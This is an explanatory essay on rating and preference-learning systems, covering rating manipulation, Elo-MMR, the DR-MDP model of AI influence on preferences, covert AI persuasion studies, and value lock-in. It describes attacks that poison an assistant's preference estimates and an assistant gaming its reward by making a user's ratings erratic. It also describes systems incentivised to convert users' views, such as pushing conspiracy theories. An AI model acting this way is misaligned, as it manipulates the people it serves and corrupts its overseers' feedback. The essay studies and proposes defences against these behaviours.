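EbTech also simulated how much a player could gain by cheating, using the contest record of tourist, a top competitor. In the simulation, he played normally for 45 rounds. For the next 45, he came last on purpose whenever his rating was above 2975, and then he played normally for 15 more. He finished on 3807, 523 points above the 3284 he reached with honest play. The simulation used TopCoder's formula rather than Glicko-2, and few people would throw contests for that long, but the gain is too large to ignore.

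### A rating that better results never lower

Ebtekar and Liu designed a replacement, Elo-MMR, named partly after Elo, the older chess system. After each contest it estimates how well a player performed from the final ranking. Every past performance then pulls the rating towards itself, and the rating settles where the pulls balance:

sum over past contests of weight × tanh((rating − performance) / c) = 0

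Here c is about 1.1 times the typical size of the noise. The tanh curve levels off, so a performance far from the rating pulls hardly more than one at a moderate distance. The weights fade with time, as in a delta rule. (The full system also shifts some of the old weight to a pull that doesn't level off.)

Ebtekar and Liu prove that a better result in any past contest never leaves a player with a lower rating today. A better performance pulls the rating up without changing how much later performances count, because the weights fade at a pace that doesn't depend on results. In Glicko-2, a bad result can increase the weight of the good ones that follow. The proof assumes that the player enters the same contests either way and that everyone else's ratings and relative rankings stay the same, so it doesn't rule out gains from choosing when to compete.

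Elo-MMR still adapts faster to inconsistent players. If a player's past performances lie close to their rating, even a small change in the rating away from them increases the pull of each one. If the performances are widely scattered, most already exert nearly their maximum pull, so they add little resistance to the change.

The table applies the rule to Ruth's ratings, with a noise variance of 1 and weights that fade as they do at K = 0.095. Her earlier ratings were either all 8 or evenly split between 6 and 10, and her estimate starts at 8. She then gives only zeros.

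| Zeros in a row | Delta rule, K = 0.095 | Elo-MMR rule, all 8s before | Elo-MMR rule, 6s and 10s before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When past ratings have been steady, the estimate hardly moves for three ratings, then shifts toward zero once the zeros outweigh the older ratings. A short burst has little effect on the estimate, which still catches up with a real change sooner than the delta rule does.

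The guarantee doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On TopCoder contests, Elo-MMR predicted 73.1% of pairwise results correctly, compared with 72.3% for TopCoder's system. On Codeforces contests, the figures were 78.6% and 78.5%. Ebtekar and Liu did not test Glicko-2.

### The same trick on a preference learner

The documented cases come from games and contests, so we can only infer whether this would work on an AI assistant, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an assistant's estimate of how much Ruth likes long answers is 2, and someone using her account enters three ratings of 10. At a learning rate of 0.095, those ratings move the estimate 26% of the way to 10, reaching 4.1. If earlier erratic ratings have raised the learning rate to 0.618, the same three ratings move it 94% of the way, to 9.6.

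Jointly estimating volatility and noise makes it harder for an attacker to raise a system's learning rate, but the attacker can still lower it. Rapidly alternating ratings look like noise, so the learning rate falls. If the noise estimate quadruples, the rate drops from 0.095 to 0.049, and three identical ratings move the preference estimate only 14% of the way to their value. Someone who wanted to keep an outdated estimate in place could therefore submit contradictory ratings, which would make Ruth's honest ratings count for less.

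Alternating ratings can push the learning rate up or down, depending on the timing. Some formulas separate noise from volatility by comparing neighbouring differences. For the ratings 9, 1, 9, 1, the differences have a variance of 64 and a covariance of −64. The noise estimate is then 64 and the volatility estimate is negative, which a system would have to treat as zero, so learning stops. For 9, 9, 1, 1, repeated, the variance is 32 and the covariance is zero, so all the variance is counted as volatility and the learning rate goes to 1.

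A method that uses the whole series, such as Piray and Daw's particle filter, should be harder to fool with runs of two. But no analysis of the ratings alone could distinguish an attacker who uses runs of ten from a person who really changed her mind every ten days, because both would produce the same ratings.

### Who might gain

Ruth has little reason to trick her own assistant, since she can tell it what she wants. She might try if it was holding her to an earlier request, like Alice's rule against fast food. Someone else with access to her account would have more to gain from tricking it, because a few ratings attract less attention than a written instruction.

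An organised group could do more damage to a system that learns from many people at once. The group could raise the learning rate just before a coordinated push, or freeze the estimate while everyone else's views were changing. This would be easier to hide if topics shared a volatility estimate, because the group could stir up disagreement about something harmless, such as bullet points, and then push on the topic it cared about.

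The third possible beneficiary is the AI system itself. Suppose developers reward an assistant for the satisfaction that a volatility model infers from a user's ratings. If Ruth's taste is steady and her ratings have a noise variance of 1, the estimate is typically off by 0.22 points at a learning rate of 0.095 and by 0.67 at 0.618. An assistant rewarded for high estimates would benefit from making her ratings erratic, which raises the learning rate, and then giving her a run of easy, pleasing answers. Rewarding the average estimate would remove only part of the incentive, because the average is also too high if the learning rate is high during good spells and low during bad ones.

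The assistant would not need to plan any of this. Cursor's coding model started asking more clarifying questions because its reward favoured them. This is evidence that a deployed system can learn to shape the feedback it gets, but not that one has manipulated a volatility estimate. Shaping feedback is also a different problem from changing what Ruth actually wants.

### Defences and what they cost

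The simplest defence is a limit on the learning rate. According to a reply under Norbe.7630's post, Guild Wars 2 sets minimum and maximum values for both volatility and rating uncertainty, which restricts the trick. The table shows the downside of a limit for a preference learner when a user's taste really jumps by 8 points, assuming the attacker or the change has already driven the rate to its limit.

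| Highest rate allowed | Distance moved by three false ratings | Honest ratings needed to get within a point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.095 | 26% | 21 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 78% | 5 |
| 0.618 | 94% | 3 |

A cap on the update rate slows the response to false and honest ratings equally, so the choice of cap depends on how much harm a wrong estimate would do. For prose style, a cap of 0.4 may be fine. Preventing freezing also requires a minimum rate.

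Operators can instead slow down the volatility estimate. The comment in gno.land's code suggests a τ as low as 0.2 where very improbable results are likely. By the same calculation as before, tripling the volatility would then take about 3,100 perfect sets instead of 500. But the estimate would respond just as slowly when a player really had become less predictable, so estimating volatility would make little difference.

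Limiting how much each source can contribute works against groups. If 1,000 people each rate a new style of answer once and 50 accounts rate it 40 times each, the 50 accounts supply two thirds of the ratings, but they would supply under 5% if each account counted only once. The limit fails if the group can create accounts freely, and it delays the response to honest people who rate often because something has changed for them. It doesn't help with a personal profile, where all the evidence comes from one account.

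With monotone updates like Elo-MMR's, someone who wants Ruth's estimate at 0 does best by entering zeros every time, and gains nothing in the end by mixing in 10s first. Entering only zeros still works, though, and eight were enough in the example. An attacker who needs the estimate to look normal until a particular day could also still enter erratic ratings beforehand, since three zeros moved the estimate by 1.7 points after erratic ratings and by only 0.4 after steady ones. The drawback of monotone updates is that a real change takes several ratings to register.

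Another option is to let the estimate move freely but not act on it while it is uncertain. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* describes how Lichess tightened the limit on rating uncertainty for its leaderboards, so that players who stopped after a lucky peak soon dropped off. In the five-game example, tripling the volatility raises a player's typical rating error from about 40 points to 66, so a limit of 50 would exclude the cheat. An assistant could wait for its estimate to settle before making a change that is hard to reverse. It would track Ruth's preferences as quickly as before but act on some real changes late.

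Volatility can also be adjusted using information from outside the ratings. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) adjusts football teams' volatility at fixed points, such as after a transfer window, in addition to the usual updates. Its best model, which also used other information such as home advantage, had a 4% lower prediction error than standard Glicko-2. If an assistant raised its learning rate only after events like a new job, erratic ratings would no longer affect the rate. But the assistant would miss changes that had no visible cause, and a user could still raise the rate by inventing an event.

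Keeping a rating system's parameters secret is a weaker defence. Bodwin and Zhang report that some systems do this to discourage strategic play, but they object that it makes errors harder to find. Niantic's secrecy did not stop strategic play in Pokémon Go.

Asking the user to confirm a large change causes almost no delay when the user is honest and replies immediately. For a model shared by many people, developers should ask a random sample of users, because the people who sent the surprising ratings would simply confirm them. If the assistant's reward depends on the answer, a separate system should ask the question. None of this helps if the attacker is the one answering, so a change with serious consequences would also need a check that the owner still controls the account.

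## When the AI changes the preferences it is tracking

In all the models so far, Ruth's taste changes independently of her assistant, but the assistant might also change it. After a year of short answers, Ruth may have got used to skimming and lost patience with anything longer. The assistant's estimate that she likes short answers would then be accurate, partly because the assistant had changed her taste.

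### Preferences as part of the state

Carroll and colleagues model this with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

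A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two formulas change:

probability of the next state s′ and next cognitive state θ′ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward for a step, as judged by someone in cognitive state θ = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The system's action a can now change the person as well as the world, and the same person can score the same step differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. They say a policy influences someone if the person's cognitive state θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

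In their main example, a system can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Natural Bob | Converted Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the system earns whatever score Bob gives at the time, much as a recommender earns clicks. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more, 20 against 0. Converting Bob earns more over three steps, 100 against 30, and over ten, 800 against 100. Any system that looks more than two steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, although he strongly objects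 beforehand.

If conversion is so bad, natural Bob arguably should have given it a lower score. To prevent it over 100 steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −8,900. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

The result also doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove it for a class of settings in which a person has two possible cognitive states, nothing is random, and the change is permanent. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon always has an incentive to cause the change.

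### Why faster tracking does not help

The system in this example knew Bob's preferences exactly at every step, so better estimates can't remove the incentive. A faster learning rate actually strengthens it. Suppose the system tracks Bob's opinion of conspiracy theories with a delta rule, starts at −100, and earns its own updated estimate at each step instead of his true score. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, its total over H steps is

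100H − 200 × (1 − (1 − K)^H) / K

The table shows how far ahead the system must look before this exceeds the 10H it would earn by doing nothing.

| Learning rate K | Shortest horizon at which converting Bob pays |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 steps |
| 0.5 | 5 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 steps |
| 0.01 | 189 steps |
| 0 | Never |

A slow system takes longer to benefit from the change in Bob's opinion, because it keeps scoring him by his old opinion for a while. A hierarchical volatility model would benefit sooner, because surprises such as his sudden reversal raise its learning rate.

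An update rate of zero removes the incentive in this case but freezes the system on the first preferences it learned. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, the system's best policy would be to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system periodically might not help, because converted Bob would ask for more of the same.

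Shortening the horizon to two steps would also protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### How much an assistant can change opinions

Bob changes his mind completely after one exposure, but real people are harder to move, at least when the persuasion is hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that argued against their existing view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the unmodified chatbot, and some of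 them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

Part of the difference arose because only 60% of the people with the covert version ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average shift among those exposed was about 0.057 standard deviations, still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. However, the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, so some of it may have faded later. In a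 side experiment that paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, an effect of 0.17 had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

These results are reassuring about an assistant with hidden instructions on a single political topic, but less so about Ruth's taste in answers. Her assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence her, because every answer exposes her to a style. Velez and colleagues also chose which opinion to target, whereas a system trained to get high ratings could end up shifting whichever preferences are easiest to change.

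### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in which version of a person scores each step. Their test cases include Bob and Derek. Derek dreams of being a poet but would be unhappy as one, and he won't start without encouragement from his AI assistant. The table gives the best policy under each notion, assuming that Bob starts in his natural state.

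| Notion | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
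| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone |

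Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because only the preferences they hold at the end count. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob earns 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human comparisons similar to final reward, because people judge answers after reading them. They see sycophancy as one result of this training.

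The initial reward objective fails Derek less obviously. A life of poetry is best by his original standards, so the system pushes him into it and keeps him there, even though he then rates it −10 at every step. The natural shifts objective has the same problem, because Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without the system. The myopic reward objective also encourages him to pursue poetry, and it permits clickbait.

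Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, both proposed by Carroll and colleagues, avoid changing Bob's and Derek's preferences, but they do so by taking no action in either case. ParetoUD first discards every policy that at least one reachable version of the person would rate below inaction. It then picks a remaining policy where any switch that helps one version would hurt another. Natural Bob rates inaction at 10 and exposure at −100, so only inaction remains.

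Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. That is probably right, but it can also be too permissive. In another of the examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one unit short of his target. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because no version of Charlie prefers inaction. Yet his own score drops from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still misses his target.

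Several of these notions also depend on a clear definition of doing nothing. That is easy to give for an assistant that can stay silent, but harder for a recommender, which always has to show something.

### Which changes a system should follow

Carroll and colleagues used the same numbers as Bob's in a second example. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, the rule must also depend on something about how the change happens or what the person thinks of it.

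An obvious approach is to ask the person beforehand. Pettigrew describes a character, Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, and plans to spend time with a friend who has the balance right. An assistant that helped him would cause a change he had asked for. The DR-MDP framework cannot represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes, not changes from one set of preferences to another.

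But people may be unable to judge some changes in advance. In *The Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul asks her audience to imagine being invited to become a vampire. Those who have accepted say that it is wonderful but that no human can understand what it is like. Her main real example is parenthood. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, Paul holds that nobody can make such decisions rationally, because we don't know what the experience will be like and because it will change how we value things.

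Most of the objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* concern the first reason. Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone evidence of what parenthood is like, and Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can build on the experience of babysitting to imagine it. Paul replies that anyone who had learned enough this way had already been transformed by the earlier experience. This reply keeps the definition intact but means that fewer decisions count as transformative.

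Moss's work on probabilistic knowledge suggests that an assistant with data on many users may not solve the problem by giving people the odds. Suppose half of all parents describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who can't rule out being in the second group doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. More data would help only if it covered the differences between people that change the odds.

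Better predictions would not address Paul's second reason. The system in Bob's example could predict exactly how he would feel after conversion, but that didn't settle whether his later approval should count. Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that cases like Paul's, in which a later experience transforms the person, raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. In the simplest such theory, people judge every outcome by the values they hold when they choose. For an AI system, this is the initial-reward notion, which risks lock-in.

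Asking people afterwards can also mislead. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child so much that she prefers having had them to any alternative. Her later approval would be sincere, but it's a poor reason not to wait. Cheragh, a novelist, would instead regret either choice. If she didn't write her book, she would wish she had, but writing it would raise her standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered.

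Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and choose by a weighted average of their values. Aneri, for example, must choose between police training and a conservation job. She now values independence too much to enjoy police work, but she expects the training to change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her present self scores conservation at 7 and police work at 4, and that her future self as a police officer would score police work at 8. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same, so her future self would also score it at 7. The weighted average then favors police work only if her present self has less than a quarter of the weight.

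These weights have a different purpose from a learning rate. A delta rule gives an old rating some weight because the rating is evidence of what Ruth wants now. Pettigrew asks whether past values might matter even when we know the person has abandoned them, as with Blandine, who longed for years to be a musician and now cares only about physics.

The weighted average also requires scores from different selves to be comparable. If a point on converted Bob's scale were worth only a tenth of a point on natural Bob's, converting him would not be worthwhile at any horizon. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem, but a system that learns each self's scores separately has no obvious way to put them on one scale.

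Pettigrew writes about people deciding for themselves, but an AI system that chooses for someone can create the future selves whose preferences it then counts. By the same calculation as for Aneri, converting Bob is the better choice unless his natural self has at least 45% of the weight. If his selves at all ten steps counted equally, his natural self would have only 10%. Selves that exist because of the system's influence should therefore get less weight, at least if the person didn't ask for the change.

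### People who are still finding out what they like

A person's choices can change even when their preferences do not. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The person's true preferences stay fixed, and the observer never sees how much the person enjoyed anything.

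How well the observer can recommend depends on how the person learns. A "no-regret" learner may make mistakes, but their average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by assuming that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If the learner's mistakes add up to a loss of at most f(T) over T steps, and no single mistake loses more than 1, the observer's recommendations lose at most 1 + f(T) in total. With f(T) = √T, that bound averages 0.11 per step over 100 steps and about 0.01 over 10,000.

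However, the observer can't learn how much such a person likes the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inference, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated scores grows in proportion to time. For example, once Ruth has settled on short answers, she picks them every time, whether she would rate long ones 7 or 2. An assistant could infer that she prefers short answers, but not how much she would mind getting long ones.

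The second kind of learner keeps making slips. They choose options with probabilities that depend on their estimates of the options' scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and those estimates approach the true scores over time. The slips are informative because people choose a close second more often than a distant one. The observer can recover all the scores by counting how often the person has chosen each option, provided the sum of the scores is known. Guarantees are still only conjectured for how well the observer picks the best option and how closely it matches the person's choice probabilities.

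Copying the latest choice is a delta rule with a learning rate of 1, while counting all choices equally gives the nth choice a rate of 1/n. To choose between these methods, a developer has to decide whether a new user's odd choices are exploration that will soon stop or slips that will continue. Neither result covers someone whose real preferences are drifting, or a system whose suggestions affect what the person tries.

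### Limiting the influence itself

Kanwal and Tran propose to govern preference change directly. Their system would still try to improve people's well-being, but under five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should not regret the result by the standards they hold at the end.
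- **Bounded influence:** preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would let the system convert Bob to conspiracy theories, because he approves afterwards, and a strict version would rule out both of Cheragh's options. Epistemic integrity works better because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's: conspiracy theories give him false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead her. But it wouldn't stop an assistant from gradually giving Ruth a taste for short answers, which requires no false belief, so her case would need a limit on influence.

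Kanwal and Tran define that limit by comparing a person's expected preferences with and without the system:

gap(t) = distance between expected preferences at step t with the system and under a baseline

sum of gap(t) over all steps ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ at every step

The formula uses δ to limit gap(t), the whole distance from the baseline, although they describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. A system could therefore move someone by the full δ in one conversation. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The total budget B also counts early lasting shifts more heavily than late ones. A lasting shift of 0.1 on the first of 100 days uses 10 units of the budget, while the same shift on the last day uses 0.1, so a system could save most of its influence for the end.

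Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open. They suggest that the right baseline for a teaching assistant might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. Nobody can observe what a particular user would have wanted without the system. Developers can estimate this for a group by randomly giving some people a different version, but detecting small effects requires large groups. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison, and their estimate of the covert effect, 0.034, still had a standard error of 0.018.

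Group averages can also hide influence. The covert chatbot argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents, so the average opinion of all users would hide much of the change. To enforce an influence budget, a developer would have to measure how far each person's opinion moved from where it started.

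## When a whole society's values move: a 2026 model from Google DeepMind

An assistant's influence on one person may be too small to measure but still matter if almost everyone has an assistant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this situation mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, society's norms keep changing, and each assistant pulls its user back towards values the user held a while ago. They argue that this can lead to value lock-in, in which outdated values persist because systems built on them hold back change.

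### The equations

Take a single value, such as how much privacy people should give up for convenience, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model tracks three positions on that scale. E, the environment, is the position that best fits current social conditions. V is Ruth's own position, and M is her assistant's picture of it. At each step,

change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The first equation is the delta rule with learning rate λ. In the second, w is the rate at which Ruth adapts to society through her own experience, and α is the strength of the assistant's pull. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", a usage they note is not standard. In the equations α measures only the assistant's influence, so an assistant could carry out Ruth's wishes faithfully and still have an α close to zero.

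The simulations have 1,000 users and 60 values, 40 common to everyone and 20 belonging to particular groups. Users' values also move towards their friends' average and change slightly at random. When everyone faces the same environment, the friends' influence cancels out of the population average, so the two equations are enough to work out how far people lag.

### The lag under steady drift

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed v. After a while Ruth and her assistant move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The change in M must then equal v, which gives

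V − M = v/λ

Setting the change in V to v as well gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and so

E − V = v(α + λ) / (λw)

Without the assistant's pull, Ruth would trail the environment by v/w. The pull multiplies that lag by 1 + α/λ. The table uses the model's default speed (v = 0.002) and adaptation rate (w = 0.05). The last column divides Ruth's lag by v to show how many steps ago society was where she is now.

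| Assistant | α | λ | Assistant behind Ruth | Ruth behind society | Ruth's lag in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No influence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 40 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 120 |
| Slow learner, weak influence | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 30 |

The last two rows have the same learning rate, but Ruth's lag is four times larger when the assistant has more influence. A slow assistant is out of date itself, and if it has a lot of influence, it keeps its user out of date too.

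The default α is twice w, so for the same gap the assistant pulls Ruth twice as hard as everything she learns from society. Nobody has measured α. The persuasion experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite show that AI can move people towards a chosen position, which is different from pulling them back to their own past views. The covert chatbot that argued about basic income had a tiny effect, which suggests that an assistant's unprompted influence on political views may be weak.

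In the model, Ruth is likely to keep using an outdated assistant if its picture of her values is close enough. The chance that she uses it is exp(−5 × gap²), where the gap is the distance between her values and that picture. For the slow learner, the gap is 0.10, so the chance is still 95%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because usage stays high as long as the two agree, even if both have fallen behind society. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding the gap. But the equation for V doesn't include usage, so the assistant would still exert its full pull on a user who had given it up.

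In an extension of the model, the assistant also filters what Ruth learns about the world, so a share φ of what she takes for society is the assistant's picture of her. This raises the pull of that picture to α + φw and cuts her adaptation rate to w(1 − φ). With the default values and φ = 0.5, her lag grows from 0.08 to 0.18.

These lags are large partly because the drift never changes direction. In the simulations, the environment takes steps of length 0.002 in random directions. If we apply the two equations to this random walk and leave out users' own random changes, the typical lag is 0.006 without influence, 0.009 with the defaults and 0.013 for the slow learner. The steady-drift result is therefore not a lower bound on the error under random drift when the walk has no preferred direction, although Tomašev and colleagues present it as one. An outdated picture of society's values does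 much more harm when those values keep moving the same way, or jump, than when they drift at random.

### Recovery from a shock

To study sudden changes, Tomašev and colleagues shifted the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until users' average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility means how closely a user's values, or the assistant's picture of those values when it acts for the user, match the environment. Recovery took longer as α increased. When the researchers varied both α and λ, recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Raising λ removed much of the delay.

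A separate run of 150 steps included a shock of 1.5 at step 30. With α = 0.1, users fell far behind and then recovered quickly. With α = 0.5, users seemed stuck, and kept using their assistants throughout.

"Stuck" is too strong for this. If λ was 0.1, the equations imply that users close half the gap in about 80 steps, so 37% of it would remain when the run ended. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in the basic model. The model produces long delays, and whether a delay amounts to lock-in depends on how long a step is. Eighty steps would take a few months if each step is a day, but more than six years if each is a month.

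### When institutions follow the public

So far, society moves regardless of what people think. In another version of the model, laws and institutions also respond to the public's average values, at a rate κ:

change in E = outside drift + κ(average V − E)

People who lag behind now hold society back. Substituting their lag into this equation gives society's steady speed:

speed = outside drift / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

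With κ = 0.05 and the other defaults, society moves a third as fast as the outside drift. With λ = 0.02, it moves a seventh as fast. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because the assistants slow both people and institutions.

The assistants cause only part of that slowdown. With no AI influence, society would still move at only half the speed of the outside drift, because people take time to adapt and the institutions wait for them. That is roughly what one would want from a democracy. Because society moves more slowly, people also lag behind it less, by 0.027 with the default assistant compared with 0.08 when institutions ignore them. By the model's own measure of utility, users are better off under double stagnation, and it counts as a loss only if the outside drift is a change for the better.

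### Adding noise to the observations

In every version, the assistants observe their users' values exactly. With perfect observations there is no reason to learn slowly, so the best learning rate is 1. Real assistants have to infer values from noisy ratings, choices and remarks.

To see what noise changes, suppose that Ruth's values move at a steady speed v whatever the assistant does, and that each observation has random error with standard deviation σ. The assistant's mean squared error is then

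v²/λ² + λσ²/(2 − λ)

The first term is the square of the lag, and the second is the error from following noise. The table uses v = 0.002 and σ = 0.1.

| λ | Squared lag | Error from noise | Typical total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.043 |
| 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 0.00004 | 0.0018 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |

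The error is lowest near λ = 0.11. An assistant that copies each new observation outright does as badly as one that learns at a rate of 0.02, although the first is erratic and the second is 50 steps out of date.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate for any speed and noise level:

λ³ / (2 − λ)² = v²/σ²

When λ is small, this is close to (2v/σ)^(2/3), so doubling the speed of drift raises the best rate by about 60%. For a random walk, doubling the size of the steps nearly doubles the best rate. The best rate also depends on the number of values. If all 60 values had noise of 0.1 and society drifted along only one of them, the rate with the lowest total error would be about 0.03, because a faster rate would add noise to the other 59 estimates for no benefit.

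The best rate is higher if the assistant influences Ruth, because slow learning then leaves her behind society and the assistant behind her. With the default α and w and the same noise in one value, the two equations bring the assistant's picture closest to society at a λ of about 0.3. Faster learning still brings Ruth's own position closer to society, because she averages out much of the noise that reaches her through the assistant. Noise therefore weakens the argument for fast learning but doesn't overturn it. A developer who wants an accurate picture of the user would choose a lower rate than one who mainly fears lock-in.

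### A learning rate that rises after a shock

Tomašev and colleagues also let both rates change over time. After a shock, the assistant reduces its pull in proportion to the square of the user's distance from the environment, and learns faster according to

λ = baseline + η(V − E)²

where η sets how strongly the rate reacts. In their simulation, reducing the pull alone let users adapt, but the assistant's picture stayed near the old values and dragged users part of the way back when the pull returned. Raising λ at the same time largely prevented this.

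This resembles a hierarchical volatility model, except that it reacts to the user's distance from E instead of to prediction errors. No assistant can observe E, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a developer would need proxy signals.

The most obvious proxy is the gap between Ruth's behaviour and the assistant's picture of her, but it is weakest when it is most needed. After a shock of 1.5, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the gap never exceeds about 0.11, because the assistant slows the change in Ruth's values enough to keep up with it. With α = 0.1, the gap reaches 0.26. The smaller gap would be easy to miss in observations with noise of 0.1. News about the world might help, just as news of Ruth's new job helps with her personal tastes, but someone would still have to decide which events ought to change people's values.

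The researchers also warn that rapid adjustment could cause oscillation. Their continuous equations cannot oscillate when the rates are fixed, but the adaptive rule could cause oscillation in a system that updates step by step, because it puts no ceiling on the rate λ. If the baseline is 0.1 and η is 0.5, a distance of 1.5 gives a rate of about 1.2, and the assistant's estimate overshoots the user's actual values. Capping λ at 1 would prevent this overshoot, but not overreaction to noise.

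### Slow or fast updating for shared values

In the model, success means keeping up with society. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a stronger tie to past preferences might protect people in some catastrophes. The table shows how much protection their equations give. In the third column, the environment jumps by 0.8 for ten steps and then returns to its earlier level, as in a panic, while in the last column the jump is permanent.

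| Assistant | Rates | How far users move during the panic | Steps to close half the gap after a lasting change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No influence | α = 0 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Strong influence, slow learning | α = 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 80 |
| Strong influence, fast learning | α = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 28 |

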